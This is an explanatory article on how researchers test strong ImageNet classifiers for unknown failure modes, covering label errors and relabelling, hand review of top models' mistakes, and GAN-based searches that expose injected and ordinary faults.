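# Testing strong ImageNet classifiers for unknown failure modes

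## Failures, faults and the problem of knowing the right answer

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "bee" or "palace". Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled photographs sets the values of these weights. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on photographs kept out of training. A classifier can score very well on those photographs and still repeatedly misclassify one kind of image that is very rare among them. Testing for unknown failure modes means looking for such kinds of image without knowing beforehand what they are. Researchers do this partly by examining a classifier's mistakes on real photographs, and partly by producing new test pictures with image generators.

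### ImageNet-1k and accuracy

Most of this research uses ImageNet-1k, the dataset of a recognition contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They chose 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, queried image search engines for each category's names in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its category. Since 2012 the dataset has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so "test accuracy" on ImageNet nearly always means accuracy on the validation set, which has 50 images per class.

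The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose label matches the classifier's highest-scoring class. A pretrained classifier has weights that somebody has already trained and published, so a tester can download and run it immediately. PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026) documents timm, a public library offering such weights for a very large number of network designs.

The best ImageNet classifiers now get about nine images in ten right. In Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 ImageNet-1k Models*, EVA-02 Large, a network with 305 million weights, scores highest, at 90.05%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set, judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, and measured EVA-02 at 91.38% on the 48,114 images that do show one of the classes. EVA-02 was trained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. Networks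 trained on ImageNet-1k alone score lower, and *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0%. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3%, a record for training only a simple linear classifier on top of an unchanged pretrained network. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.9% on the corrected labels for ResNet50, an older and much smaller network.

On the corrected labels, EVA-02 still misclassifies roughly 4,100 images, or about four per class. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors in a class have anything in common.

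### One wrong answer, and the reason behind many

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, define failure formally. For an image x, the classifier f gives every class y a confidence f_y(x), and its prediction f_pred(x) is the class with the highest confidence. An oracle O gives the correct class O(x). The test on x fails if

f_pred(x) ≠ O(x),

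and x is then a failing case. The definition assumes that each image has one right answer. Volkov and colleagues found objects of more than one class in a third of the validation images, and they count any of those classes as correct. Under that rule the classifier fails only if its prediction lies outside the whole set of right answers.

A fault is a systematic tendency of the model that produces failing cases of one kind. For example, a classifier that treats flowers as evidence of a bee will mislabel flies on daisies, roses and other flowers as bees. A tester could collect a thousand of these failures and have found only one fault. For this reason, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call it highly misleading to compare testing methods by how many failures they find.

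In ordinary software, a programmer can often point to the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line, and its individual weights need not have a meaning that people can understand. Dunn and colleagues concede that a fault in a network is hard to define. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, estimate the number of faults by grouping mispredicted images with similar features and counting each group as one fault. They assume that similar images fail for similar reasons, which is plausible but needs checking.

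*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) defines one common form of fault more sharply. It calls a feature irrelevant to the task if changing it alone never changes the correct label, and it calls an irrelevant feature spurious if changing it alone has a large effect on the model's prediction. The flower under the fly fits this definition, as would a camera angle that hardly ever appeared in the training data.

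Faults also differ in origin. Experimenters create an injected fault on purpose, by training a model on images whose labels teach it a chosen bias. Dunn and colleagues, for instance, trained one classifier to answer "palace" when the sky was clear and "castle" when it was cloudy, so they knew what a search should find and could score it. An ordinary fault arises in normal training from regularities in the photographs, and there is no known answer to score a search against. The feature behind it may not have a name, because nothing in training rewards a network for using human concepts. An unknown failure mode is an ordinary fault that nobody had described before the search. Success on injected faults doesn't show, without further argument, that a method can find unknown ones.

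### Why a high accuracy hides faults

A classifier might get every photograph of a school bus in snow wrong. If 2% of school bus photographs show snow, a validation set with 50 images per class would contain one such photograph on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.98 to the 50th power, or 36%.

Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of the other school buses. Its expected accuracy on the class is then 0.98 × 90%, or 88.2%, instead of the 90% it would have been without the fault. The variance of an accuracy p measured on n images is p(1 − p)/n, the formula Rozumnyi and colleagues use to check whether their benchmark is large enough. For p = 0.9 and n = 50, the standard error, which is the square root of that variance, is 4.2 percentage points, or about two images. Total failure on snowy buses therefore lowers the expected accuracy by 1.8 points, less than half the standard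 error. The validation set would need about 1,100 photographs of school buses for a drop of that size to equal two standard errors. One more error changes the overall accuracy on 50,000 images by only 0.002 points, too little for anyone to notice.

The difficulty is thinking to test snow at all. Once a tester does, the failure is easy to confirm. Fifty photographs of school buses in snow form a slice, a group of images that share a feature and on which accuracy can be measured separately. If the classifier gets all fifty wrong when only five errors were expected, it clearly fails on that slice.

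More validation images would not entirely solve this problem. Russakovsky and colleagues collected the validation photographs with the same strategy as the training photographs, so the two sets tend to share accidental patterns. If bees mostly sit on flowers in both sets, for example, a classifier that relies on the flowers gains validation accuracy.

### The oracle problem

Testing a classifier beyond its validation set requires new images and the correct answer for each one. Getting those answers is the oracle problem. Dunn and colleagues point out that if a program could compute O(x), nobody would have needed to train f to approximate it.

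People can serve as the oracle, but each image may need many votes. ImageNet's organisers had at least ten workers vote on each image in an initial sample from every category, to learn how many votes that category needed. Confirming that an image shows a Burmese cat, for example, takes more votes than confirming that it shows a cat. Collecting votes on every image is impractical for a search that tries thousands of them.

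A general-purpose AI model is not a ready substitute on this task either. Volkov and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, at 77.64% on the same 48,114 images and corrected labels. If a tester counted every disagreement between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 as an error by EVA-02, at least 13.7% of all images would be false alarms (EVA-02's accuracy of 91.38% minus GPT-5.4's 77.64%), while EVA-02's actual errors make up only 8.6%. A general-purpose model may well do better on a narrower question, such as whether a picture shows a school bus at all.

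Some testers look for faults without knowing the correct answer. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses two common rules: a test reveals a fault if altering the image changes the model's prediction, or if two models disagree about the same image. These rules are easy to apply, but they only detect inconsistency. The paper does not treat a changed prediction as a definitive error, because the alteration may have changed what the picture shows.

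### Altering an image without altering its label

The standard way round the oracle problem starts from a seed image x whose label is known and which the classifier gets right. The tester adds a small change p to the pixel values and assumes that the label stays the same:

O(x + p) = O(x) as long as ‖p‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖p‖ measures the size of the change and ε is a limit that the tester picks. If the classifier's answer on x + p differs from the known label, x + p counts as a failing case without anyone having to look at it. To find a suitable p, the tester uses calculus to compute how the classifier's confidences change with each pixel value, moves all the values slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer, and repeats both steps until the prediction changes.

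The size of a change to an image is usually measured by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. For pixel values from 0 to 1, Dunn and colleagues give typical ImageNet limits of 3 for ℓ2 and 16/255 for ℓ∞.

An ℓ2 budget of 3 is very small. Dunn and colleagues used images of 512 by 512 pixels, which contain 786,432 colour values. The budget is enough to change every value by 0.0034, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which image files ordinarily store brightness, or to turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

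This limits which faults the method can find. It can show that a classifier is oversensitive to changes people barely see, as networks often are, but it cannot test changes such as putting a flower under a fly, snow around a bus or clouds over a palace. Even moving a dog slightly across a lawn changes too many pixels for the method, although the image's meaning stays the same. Pixel distance can also understate a change in meaning. Dunn and colleagues cite changes with an ℓ2 size of 22 that turn an image into one of another class.

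Other methods apply hand-written transformations, such as rotation, blur or artificial fog. These may alter many pixels, but each makes one fixed kind of change regardless of what the picture contains, and a person must think of it first. To vary the content itself, a tester needs a program that can generate images.

### Generators, CLIP and FID

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones in a dataset. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. As both networks improve, the generated images come to resemble the dataset. A conditional GAN also takes a class label as input and learns to generate images of that class, so every new image has an intended label. GANs sometimes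 fail to produce whole kinds of images that appear in their training data, which is called mode dropping.

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. In training, developers mix photographs with random noise in varying proportions, from a faint grain to noise alone, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To produce a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. If the network also receives a text, such as "a fly on a white flower", each step moves towards a picture that fits the words. A tester can also steer the picture at many points in this process.

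CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for texts. As Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe it, each encoder turns its input into an embedding (a list of numbers), and both kinds of embedding lie in one shared space. Training on a huge collection of captioned images places an image close to the words that describe it. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how well a picture matches a phrase, or how alike two pictures are. CLIP can also classify an image by comparing it with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and picking the closest. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the larger of two CLIP versions at 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet this way, so CLIP is useful for checking whether a generated picture shows a bee, but it can be wrong.

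The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how far one set of images differs from another, for example generated pictures from real photographs. An older ImageNet classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of 2,048 features. For each set one computes the average μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. Then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

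where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value is zero when averages and covariances agree, and lower means more alike. FID describes whole sets only. A set can score well although some of its pictures show the wrong class, so a good FID is no evidence of label preservation, that is, of whether each picture still shows what it is supposed to show. With generated pictures that question comes back in full, and in the end researchers put it to people.

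### Why passing tests never shows that no faults remain

One failing case proves that a classifier can fail, and several similar failures are good evidence of a fault. Passing tests establish much less. If a classifier labels n randomly drawn images correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such images is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 images. The bound holds only for images drawn in the same way, and school buses in snow may make up less than 0.1% of them. If the images came from a generator that never draws snow, the bound doesn't apply to images with snow.

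Software testers partly answer this by recording how much of the program their tests have run. Full coverage does not ensure that the code is correct, but the record shows which parts nobody has tested. Researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks, for instance by counting how many artificial neurons a set of images activates. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that a few images are usually enough for a high count, and in their experiments on natural images they found no correlation between such coverage measures and the number of faults revealed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods and still lists the relation between coverage and the aims of testing among the open problems. Testers therefore have no accepted way to tell when they have searched long enough.

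## Reviewing every remaining mistake by hand

The most direct way to look for unknown failures is to list every validation image that a classifier gets wrong and have people who know the classes look at each one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this for two of the best ImageNet classifiers of the time in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). For one of the models, nearly half of the mistakes they reviewed were not clear mistakes, largely because of how ImageNet records right answers.

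### How one label per image creates false failures

ImageNet-1k gives each photograph a single label, but many photographs show several of its 1,000 classes. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that 87% of the "desktop computer" images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A classifier that predicts "monitor" for an image that shows one is correct, but the standard accuracy measure counts the prediction as a mistake if the label is "desktop computer".

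Some ImageNet classes also overlap. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and a classifier can't tell from a picture which of the two labels it was given. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tusker", which means any animal with tusks and so includes African elephants, although they have their own class.

Other labels are wrong. ImageNet's workers judged one proposed class at a time, and a wrong name can look acceptable when the right one isn't there for comparison. This is how a feather boa was labelled "quill" and a school bus "passenger car". Some errors take investigation to find. Volkov and colleagues traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a non-expert. They also found that 3.8%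 of the validation images show no ImageNet class, so any label for them is wrong. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), put that share at about 5%.

### Scoring against several right answers

Beyer and colleagues replaced each image's single label with a set of acceptable ones, called Reassessed Labels, or ReaL. Nobody can check a picture against 1,000 names, so they used the predictions of image models to make a short list of candidate classes for each image. Five experts labelled 256 images as a reference, and the candidates from a group of six models included 97.1% of the experts' labels, with about seven candidates per image.

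If all six models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without further checks. That left 24,889 images for human raters. Five raters looked at each image and answered yes, no or maybe for up to eight candidates at a time. A statistical method estimated how often each rater erred and weighted the answers accordingly. Non-experts often confuse animal species, so for animals the original label counted as a sixth rater. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because no candidate had enough support.

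ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 76.1% on the original labels to 82.9% on ReaL, and that of Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of 2020, rises from 88.4% to 90.6%. The new labels also shrink differences between models. Noisy Student led BiT-L, another strong model of that year, by 0.83 points on the original labels and by 0.01 on ReaL. The original labels reach only 90.0% when scored against ReaL as if they were a classifier's predictions, which is lower than both Noisy Student and BiT-L.

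Giving each image a single label can also inflate a score. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier that recognised every object in a picture and named one at random would score 29.9% on the "desktop computer" class. Noisy Student scored 71.1%. It had evidently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's collectors tended to record, a skill that isn't useful outside the benchmark.

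ReaL does not remove every false failure. Raters who reviewed predictions that still counted as mistakes under ReaL judged some correct and could not decide on others. Nobody had rechecked the 25,111 images on which the six models and the original label agreed, so any error they all shared remained in the labels.

### The 676 mistakes of ViT-3B

Vasudevan and colleagues used a different set of multiple labels, which covers 20,000 validation images. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, experts with extensive training in the finer class distinctions had reviewed these labels. The two classifiers were ViT-3B, which has about three billion weights, and Greedy Soups, whose weights average those of several separately trained versions of one network.

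ViT-3B gave an answer outside the accepted set on 676 of the 20,000 images, or about 3.4%. A panel of five people first reviewed whether each of these answers was really wrong. For 298 of the 676, or 44%, the panel decided that the prediction was correct, the image was ambiguous, or the existing label was wrong or problematic. This share is high given that experts had already checked the labels. The experts had built the label sets by reviewing the predictions of 72 earlier models, but a new model can give a correct answer that none of those models gave.

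The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories:

- A fine-grained error confuses two very similar classes, such as a French horn and a cornet.
- A fine-grained out-of-vocabulary error occurs when the picture shows something that has no ImageNet class and the classifier names the nearest class that exists. For example, it may call a butterflyfish a "rock beauty", which is a similar fish.
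- A non-prototypical error involves an unusual member of the right class, such as an oddly shaped whistle that the classifier takes for perfume.
- A spurious correlation makes the classifier name something absent because its usual surroundings are present. It may answer "ski" for a person in a ski mask in front of mountains, with no skis in sight.

Peychev and colleagues give the panel's counts for both models:

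| Category | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 172 |
| Fine-grained out-of-vocabulary | 54 | 26 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 19 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 32 |
| Total | 378 | 249 |

The panel also judged 155 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes to be major, meaning the reviewers found the answer obviously wrong, and the rest minor. ViT-3B therefore made a major mistake on about 0.8% of the 20,000 images.

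The categories only partly identify the classifier's faults. "Fine-grained" describes how far an answer was from the right one, but not why the classifier gave it. "Spurious correlation" does name a cause, like the flower that makes a classifier predict "bee". But 52 such errors spread over hundreds of possible classes may come from almost as many separate faults.

### Automating the panel

Manual review is slow and needs trained people, and the same reviewer may sort the same error differently on another day. Peychev and colleagues therefore wrote a program that assigns the panel's categories automatically, and ran it on 962 classifiers. It detects fine-grained errors with 161 hand-made groups of similar classes. It reports a spurious correlation if the predicted class and a class in the picture are on a list, taken from ReaL, of 1,019 pairs that often appear together in other images. It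 takes non-prototypical images from the panel's list. When several explanations fit, it picks the least severe.

The program found no explanation for 62 of ViT-3B's 378 errors. Its category matched the panel's for 73% of the others, but most of these matches were fine-grained errors. Of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlation, the program put only 7 in that category. One likely reason is that its pairs contain only ImageNet classes, which don't include snow or green pasture, so the program cannot detect a classifier's reliance on them. The panel may also have misjudged some causes, since it is harder to tell from a single picture why an answer is wrong than to see that it is wrong.

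Across the 962 classifiers, the share of unexplained errors fell as accuracy rose. For the best models, the program explained up to 85% of the errors that remained after multi-label scoring. Better classifiers thus seem to make fewer and milder mistakes. For man-made objects, however, spurious correlations made up a growing share of the errors as accuracy rose, up to 15% for the strongest models.

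### The 68 major errors

Vasudevan and colleagues built a 68-image test set called ImageNet-Major, or ImageNet-M, from the top models' obvious mistakes. They argued that a good classifier should get nearly all the images right. The best score they reported was 42 out of 68, from a fine-tuned version of CoCa, a Google model trained on images and text together.

That result is from 2022, and no newer model's score on the 68 images appears to be public. A new score would also be hard to interpret. The set is so small that one image is worth 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error of CoCa's 62% is about 6 points. The bigger problem is that the images were chosen because particular models failed on them, so a new classifier that made just as many major errors, but on other photographs, would score much higher than the old ones. To learn how many major errors a new model makes overall, somebody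 would have to review that model's own mistakes.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

A tester without a panel might save effort by keeping only the images that many classifiers get wrong, on the assumption that these are the hard ones. Several benchmarks began this way, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo (2026) tested this assumption on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 103 public classifiers. The screening rule keeps an image if a chosen number of classifiers all fail to give its original label. To find out which of the images it kept had wrong labels, Guo used the complete relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, with ReaL as a second check.

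The strictest screen kept only images that all 66 classifiers in the main group misclassified. This left 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a definite annotation had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. By the ReaL labels, the shares were 69% and 15.7%. Milder screens had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had wrong labels.

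The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that survive the screen, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

θ = πc/f.

Of all the images, 11.1% were mislabelled (π) and just under 4% survived the screen (f). Since 61% of the survivors were mislabelled (θ), about a fifth of all mislabelled images survived (c), compared with only about 1.6% of correctly labelled ones. Good classifiers fail far more reliably on images with wrong labels than on difficult images, so each tightening of the screen removes a larger share of the genuine failures than of the label errors.

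Another 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. The screen was meant to find correctly labelled pictures of one class for which no classifier predicted anything in the picture, and only 11% of the survivors, roughly 200 images, fit that description. For 71% of the survivors, at least one of the 66 supposedly failing classifiers had predicted a class that human annotators also found in the picture.

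The effect also appears outside the original validation set. ImageNet-V2 is a later collection of 10,000 photographs that follows ImageNet's procedure. All 66 classifiers failed on the same 726 photographs, and an independent human relabelling found that 67% of those had wrong labels. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images with ten classes, about 50 people had voted on each test image, and the majority disagreed with the label for only 0.8% of the images. One of the strictest screens kept 13 images, 7 of which had wrong labels.

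ImageNet-A is an exception, with about the same rate of wrong labels as ImageNet overall. One annotator reviewed 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer and reached a decision on 140. Of those, 10% had wrong labels (95% interval 5% to 16%). After the screen, people picked out clear pictures of single objects, which probably helped. The screen also let the classifiers choose among only 200 classes, and Guo found that such a restriction collects fewer wrong labels than its strictness would suggest. The 10% may be somewhat low, since the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on control images with known answers. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, together caught only one of the roughly 14 wrong labels that the annotator found in ImageNet-A.

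Some correctly labelled photographs are still hard for classifiers. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings agreed that the picture shows only its labelled class. A separate group of 36 classifiers averaged 22% accuracy on the larger set and 44% on the 444 verified images. The mistakes on the verified images are real failures, but a tester has to discard more than nine images in ten to be sure of them.

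Transfer is the share of one model's failing cases that another model also gets wrong. Testers searching for unknown failures may take high transfer as a sign that a failure is important, but it can equally mean that the expected answer is wrong, for example because a generated picture does not show the class it is supposed to show.

### Errors that persist when the image changes

Testing a classifier again on an altered copy of the same image gives more information about an error. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort each pair of answers into five groups. The classifier may be right both times, go from right to wrong (a harmful flip), go from wrong to right (a correction), repeat the same wrong answer (a persistent error), or give two different wrong answers (a changed error). If h is the share of harmful flips and r the share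 of corrections, accuracy falls by

h − r.

Persistent and changed errors don't affect this difference in accuracy, and equal numbers of flips and corrections cancel out. A classifier could get 5% of the images newly wrong and another 5% newly right with no change in accuracy.

People need to check persistent errors before treating them as faults. Persistence helps rule out accidents of a few pixels, which should not survive a change to the whole picture. But Wei and colleagues define these groups of errors by ImageNet's original single labels, so a correct answer to a wrongly labelled image will persist too. Guo's results suggest that this happens a lot. On eight new random crops of the images that all 66 classifiers had failed, the classifiers gave the original label only 0.7% of the time.

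Wei and colleagues also looked for images that a classifier gets right but would get wrong if they were photographed again. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and from prints. For each of 44 classifiers, they applied artificial corruptions to the original image files and ranked the correctly classified images by how much confidence in the right class remained. The 20% of images with the least remaining confidence contained, on average, 67% of the failures under mild screen recaptures and 45% under mild print recaptures. When the images were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean files instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%. These failures would never appear on a list of validation mistakes, because the classifier gets the original photographs right.

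### What a list of mistakes leaves out

People checked every failure in the 2022 review, which is its great strength. The images are ordinary photographs, so there is no risk that a generator drew something impossible. For each major error, reviewers looked at the image and found the model's answer plainly wrong. But human verdicts can be wrong too. ReaL and the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the validation images. On a set of difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o gave different answers from trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. Finding a fault also requires grouping the confirmed cases and checking that they share a cause.

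Reviewers never see some failures because the classifier makes the same mistake as the original label. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for EVA-02 allow an estimate of how many. EVA-02 matches the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that show an ImageNet class. It is correct on 42,570 of the images whose original label was right, so at most 42,570 of the matches can be on those images. On at least 1,370 images, then, EVA-02 gives the same wrong answer as the original label. These are about a third of its roughly 4,150 true errors, and a review of its mistakes against the original labels would miss all of them. Multiple labels reduce the problem only where someone has looked at the image afresh.

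More careful labelling of the existing images can also reveal a classifier's weaknesses. Volkov and colleagues marked objects that appear as toys, drawings or other imitations. EVA-02 gets 87.3% of such images right, compared with 91.5% of all images that show a single class. There are 410 of these images, enough to measure a difference of that size. Rarer conditions, such as school buses in snow, appear in too few images to test this way, especially in the 2022 review, which covers 20,000 images, or only about 20 per class.

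## The GAN test: injected faults first, then an untouched EfficientNet

In 2021 Dunn and colleagues searched for faults in classifiers using a GAN, which can generate as many new images as a tester wants. They first trained classifiers with eight known faults and checked whether the search exposed those faults. They then ran the same search on EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate classifiers of the time, without injecting any faults. Both experiments produced many failing cases, but the underlying fault could be identified only in the first.

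### From a seed image to a failing case

The generator is BigGAN, a conditional GAN trained on ImageNet. It takes a list of random numbers z and a class y, and returns an image g(z, y). Dunn and colleagues assume that this image shows class y, so each new z gives them a new seed image with a known label. They keep the seed if the classifier under test also predicts y.

BigGAN has 18 layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before:

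g = g₁₈ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁.

The numbers that a layer puts out are its activations. Activations in early layers mostly determine what objects the picture contains and how they are arranged, while later layers deal with materials, edges and colours. The method adds a small amount pᵢ to the activations a layer produces:

g′ᵢ(a) = gᵢ(a) + pᵢ.

The remaining layers then generate the picture from the altered activations. If the change moves a dog to the left, for instance, the later layers also fill in the grass that the dog used to cover. The method can therefore change thousands of pixels and still produce a coherent picture. Earlier searches with GANs had mostly altered only the input z, which allows fewer kinds of change. In the 2021 experiments, Dunn and colleagues altered only the first six layers, because people can most easily recognise and name the features there.

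Let p stand for all the additions together and x(p) for the resulting image, so that x(0) is the seed. The tester picks a wrong class t, the target, and the program looks for a p that makes this loss negative:

L(p) = max_{y≠t} f_y(x(p)) − f_t(x(p)) + c.

The first term is the classifier's highest confidence in any class other than the target, the second is its confidence in the target, and c is the margin by which the target must lead. Suppose the seed shows a palace, the target is "castle" and c is 0.4. If the classifier's confidence starts at 0.90 for "palace" and 0.05 for "castle", the loss is 1.25. Once "castle" reaches 0.70 and the next-highest class is at 0.20, the loss is −0.1 and the search stops.

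The program starts with p = 0 and lowers the loss in small steps, as a pixel-level search does, but it adjusts the numbers in p instead of the pixels and redraws the picture after each step. One failing case took 0.8 minutes on average, so 200 took under three hours on one graphics card. ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of different classes, and running 100 tests for each would take the same card about 150 years, so a tester has to choose which confusions to look for.

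A limit on the size of the change, ‖p‖ < ε, is supposed to keep the label the same. In practice, Dunn and colleagues relied instead on a search that grows p slowly from zero and stops at the first success. *Investigating Distributional Robustness* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) had used the same method with an explicit limit. The limit started at 1 and was multiplied by 1.03 and then increased by 0.1 after every step, reaching about 80 after 100 steps. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues also scaled the change to each activation by how much that activation normally varies, because a change of 0.5 may be small for one artificial neuron and large for another.

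The loss doesn't measure what the picture really shows. It falls when the classifier relies on an irrelevant cloud, but also when the search adds battlements that turn the palace into a real castle. A long enough search could therefore "succeed" even against a perfect classifier, so the number of failing cases means little until people have looked at the pictures.

### Eight injected faults

Dunn and colleagues injected each fault by training a classifier on several hundred ImageNet photographs, which they selected and sometimes deliberately mislabelled so that an irrelevant feature separated two classes. They then tested each classifier on two small sets of other photographs. The classifier should do well on the first set, which had the same bias as the training images, and badly on the second, which had the opposite bias.

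For each of the eight faults, they generated 200 tests, 100 in each direction, such as from a palace seed to the target "castle" and from a castle seed to the target "palace". They compared every seed with its altered version and counted a detection if the injected feature had noticeably changed in the expected way. For the classifier that used the sky to tell palaces from castles, a test counted as a detection if a palace's sky became cloudier when the target was "castle".

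The table lists the results. "A to B" means that the seed shows class A and the classifier ends up answering B.

| Class A and its injected feature | Class B and its injected feature | Detected, A to B | Detected, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf, snow | Husky, grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |
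| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Coffee mug, handle on right | Cup, handle on left | 15% | 16% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |

The average over all 1,600 tests is 44%. The search did best with colour and weather, which affect large parts of the picture, and worst with the direction an object points.

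Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low scores. One is that the classifier may have learned something other than the feature they intended it to learn. Photographs selected for one feature usually have others in common, and a network can use any of them. The check with two sets of photographs wouldn't expose this if the other feature was present in those sets too.

The other reason is that BigGAN may be bad at generating the change. It easily removes leaves from around an orange but hardly ever generates lemons with leaves, which probably explains the drop from 69% to 11%. This problem limits the whole method, because BigGAN learned from ImageNet's photographs and mostly reproduces the kinds of variation found in them. If those photographs include almost no school buses in snow, BigGAN is unlikely to generate one, and the search will miss a fault that only appears in snow.

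Editing photographs by hand could distinguish between the two explanations. If adding leaves to photographs of lemons makes the classifier predict "orange", the classifier has the fault and the generator failed to show it.

Dunn and colleagues argue that these percentages only need to be well above 0%, which is what existing methods would score. Pixel-level methods would indeed score 0%, since a barely visible change can't put clouds over a palace. But this comparison doesn't show how many of the detections the injected fault caused. Measuring that requires running the same search on a classifier without the fault. A search that moved coffee mug handles at random would move about half of them in the direction counted as a detection, so 15% may be no better than chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 94%, but photographs of volcanoes may well be greyer than photographs of alps. If so, a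 search on an unbiased classifier would also remove some colour.

The EfficientNet experiment used the same eight pairs of classes and could have supplied this baseline. Dunn and colleagues chose the pairs so that readers could compare the pictures by eye, but they did not count how often the sky clouded over or the handle moved in EfficientNet's failing cases. *Software Artifact for Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) makes their programs public, so someone could still make that count.

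They also scored the pictures themselves, knowing which feature to look for. They admit this was somewhat subjective, and published many of the pictures so that others could judge. A tester looking for an unknown fault would have to notice the feature unprompted, which is one reason results on injected faults may not carry over to real ones. Almost anyone would notice the feature at 94%, but at 9% most people would probably see a jumble of small changes.

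### EfficientNet's failing cases

EfficientNet-B4 is a smaller relative of the Noisy Student classifier that Beyer and colleagues rescored with multiple labels. Noisy Student is named for its training method, in which one network labels many extra photographs and the next network learns from them. The version of EfficientNet-B4 that Dunn and colleagues tested scores 85.16% on the ImageNet validation set.

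For each of the eight pairs of classes, the search produced at least 200 images that EfficientNet assigned to the target class with the required margin. Dunn and colleagues concluded that the method can find new faults in a state-of-the-art model. However, they did not find any feature like the cloudy sky that explained a group of the failures. The published examples are palaces that EfficientNet classifies as castles, and the changes in them don't follow a rule that one could put into words.

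Two of the eight pairs consist of overlapping classes, so some of the apparent failures are not errors. The class guide in *When does dough become a bagel?* treats "monitor" and "screen" as one class and counts every coffee mug as a cup. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also calls "monitor" and "screen" questionable as separate classes. If EfficientNet's label for a picture of a screen changes from "screen" to "monitor", both labels are right. Both are also right if its label for a coffee mug changes from "coffee mug" to "cup", but labelling a teacup "coffee mug" may be a real error. The overlap mattered less in the first experiment because that experiment tested whether the classifier used an irrelevant feature, such as whether the screen was on.

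### Whether people still see the original class

The 2021 paper relies on the human judgements from 2020 to show that its changes preserve labels. The random targets in those experiments produced some odd combinations. The search changed a classifier's answer from "volcano" to "goldfish" by darkening the sky and adding lava, and from "mountain tent" to "Norwich terrier" by flattening the mountains and adding a rock that looks rather like a dog. A person can easily agree that the second picture still shows a tent, but might also find the classifier's error excusable because of the rock.

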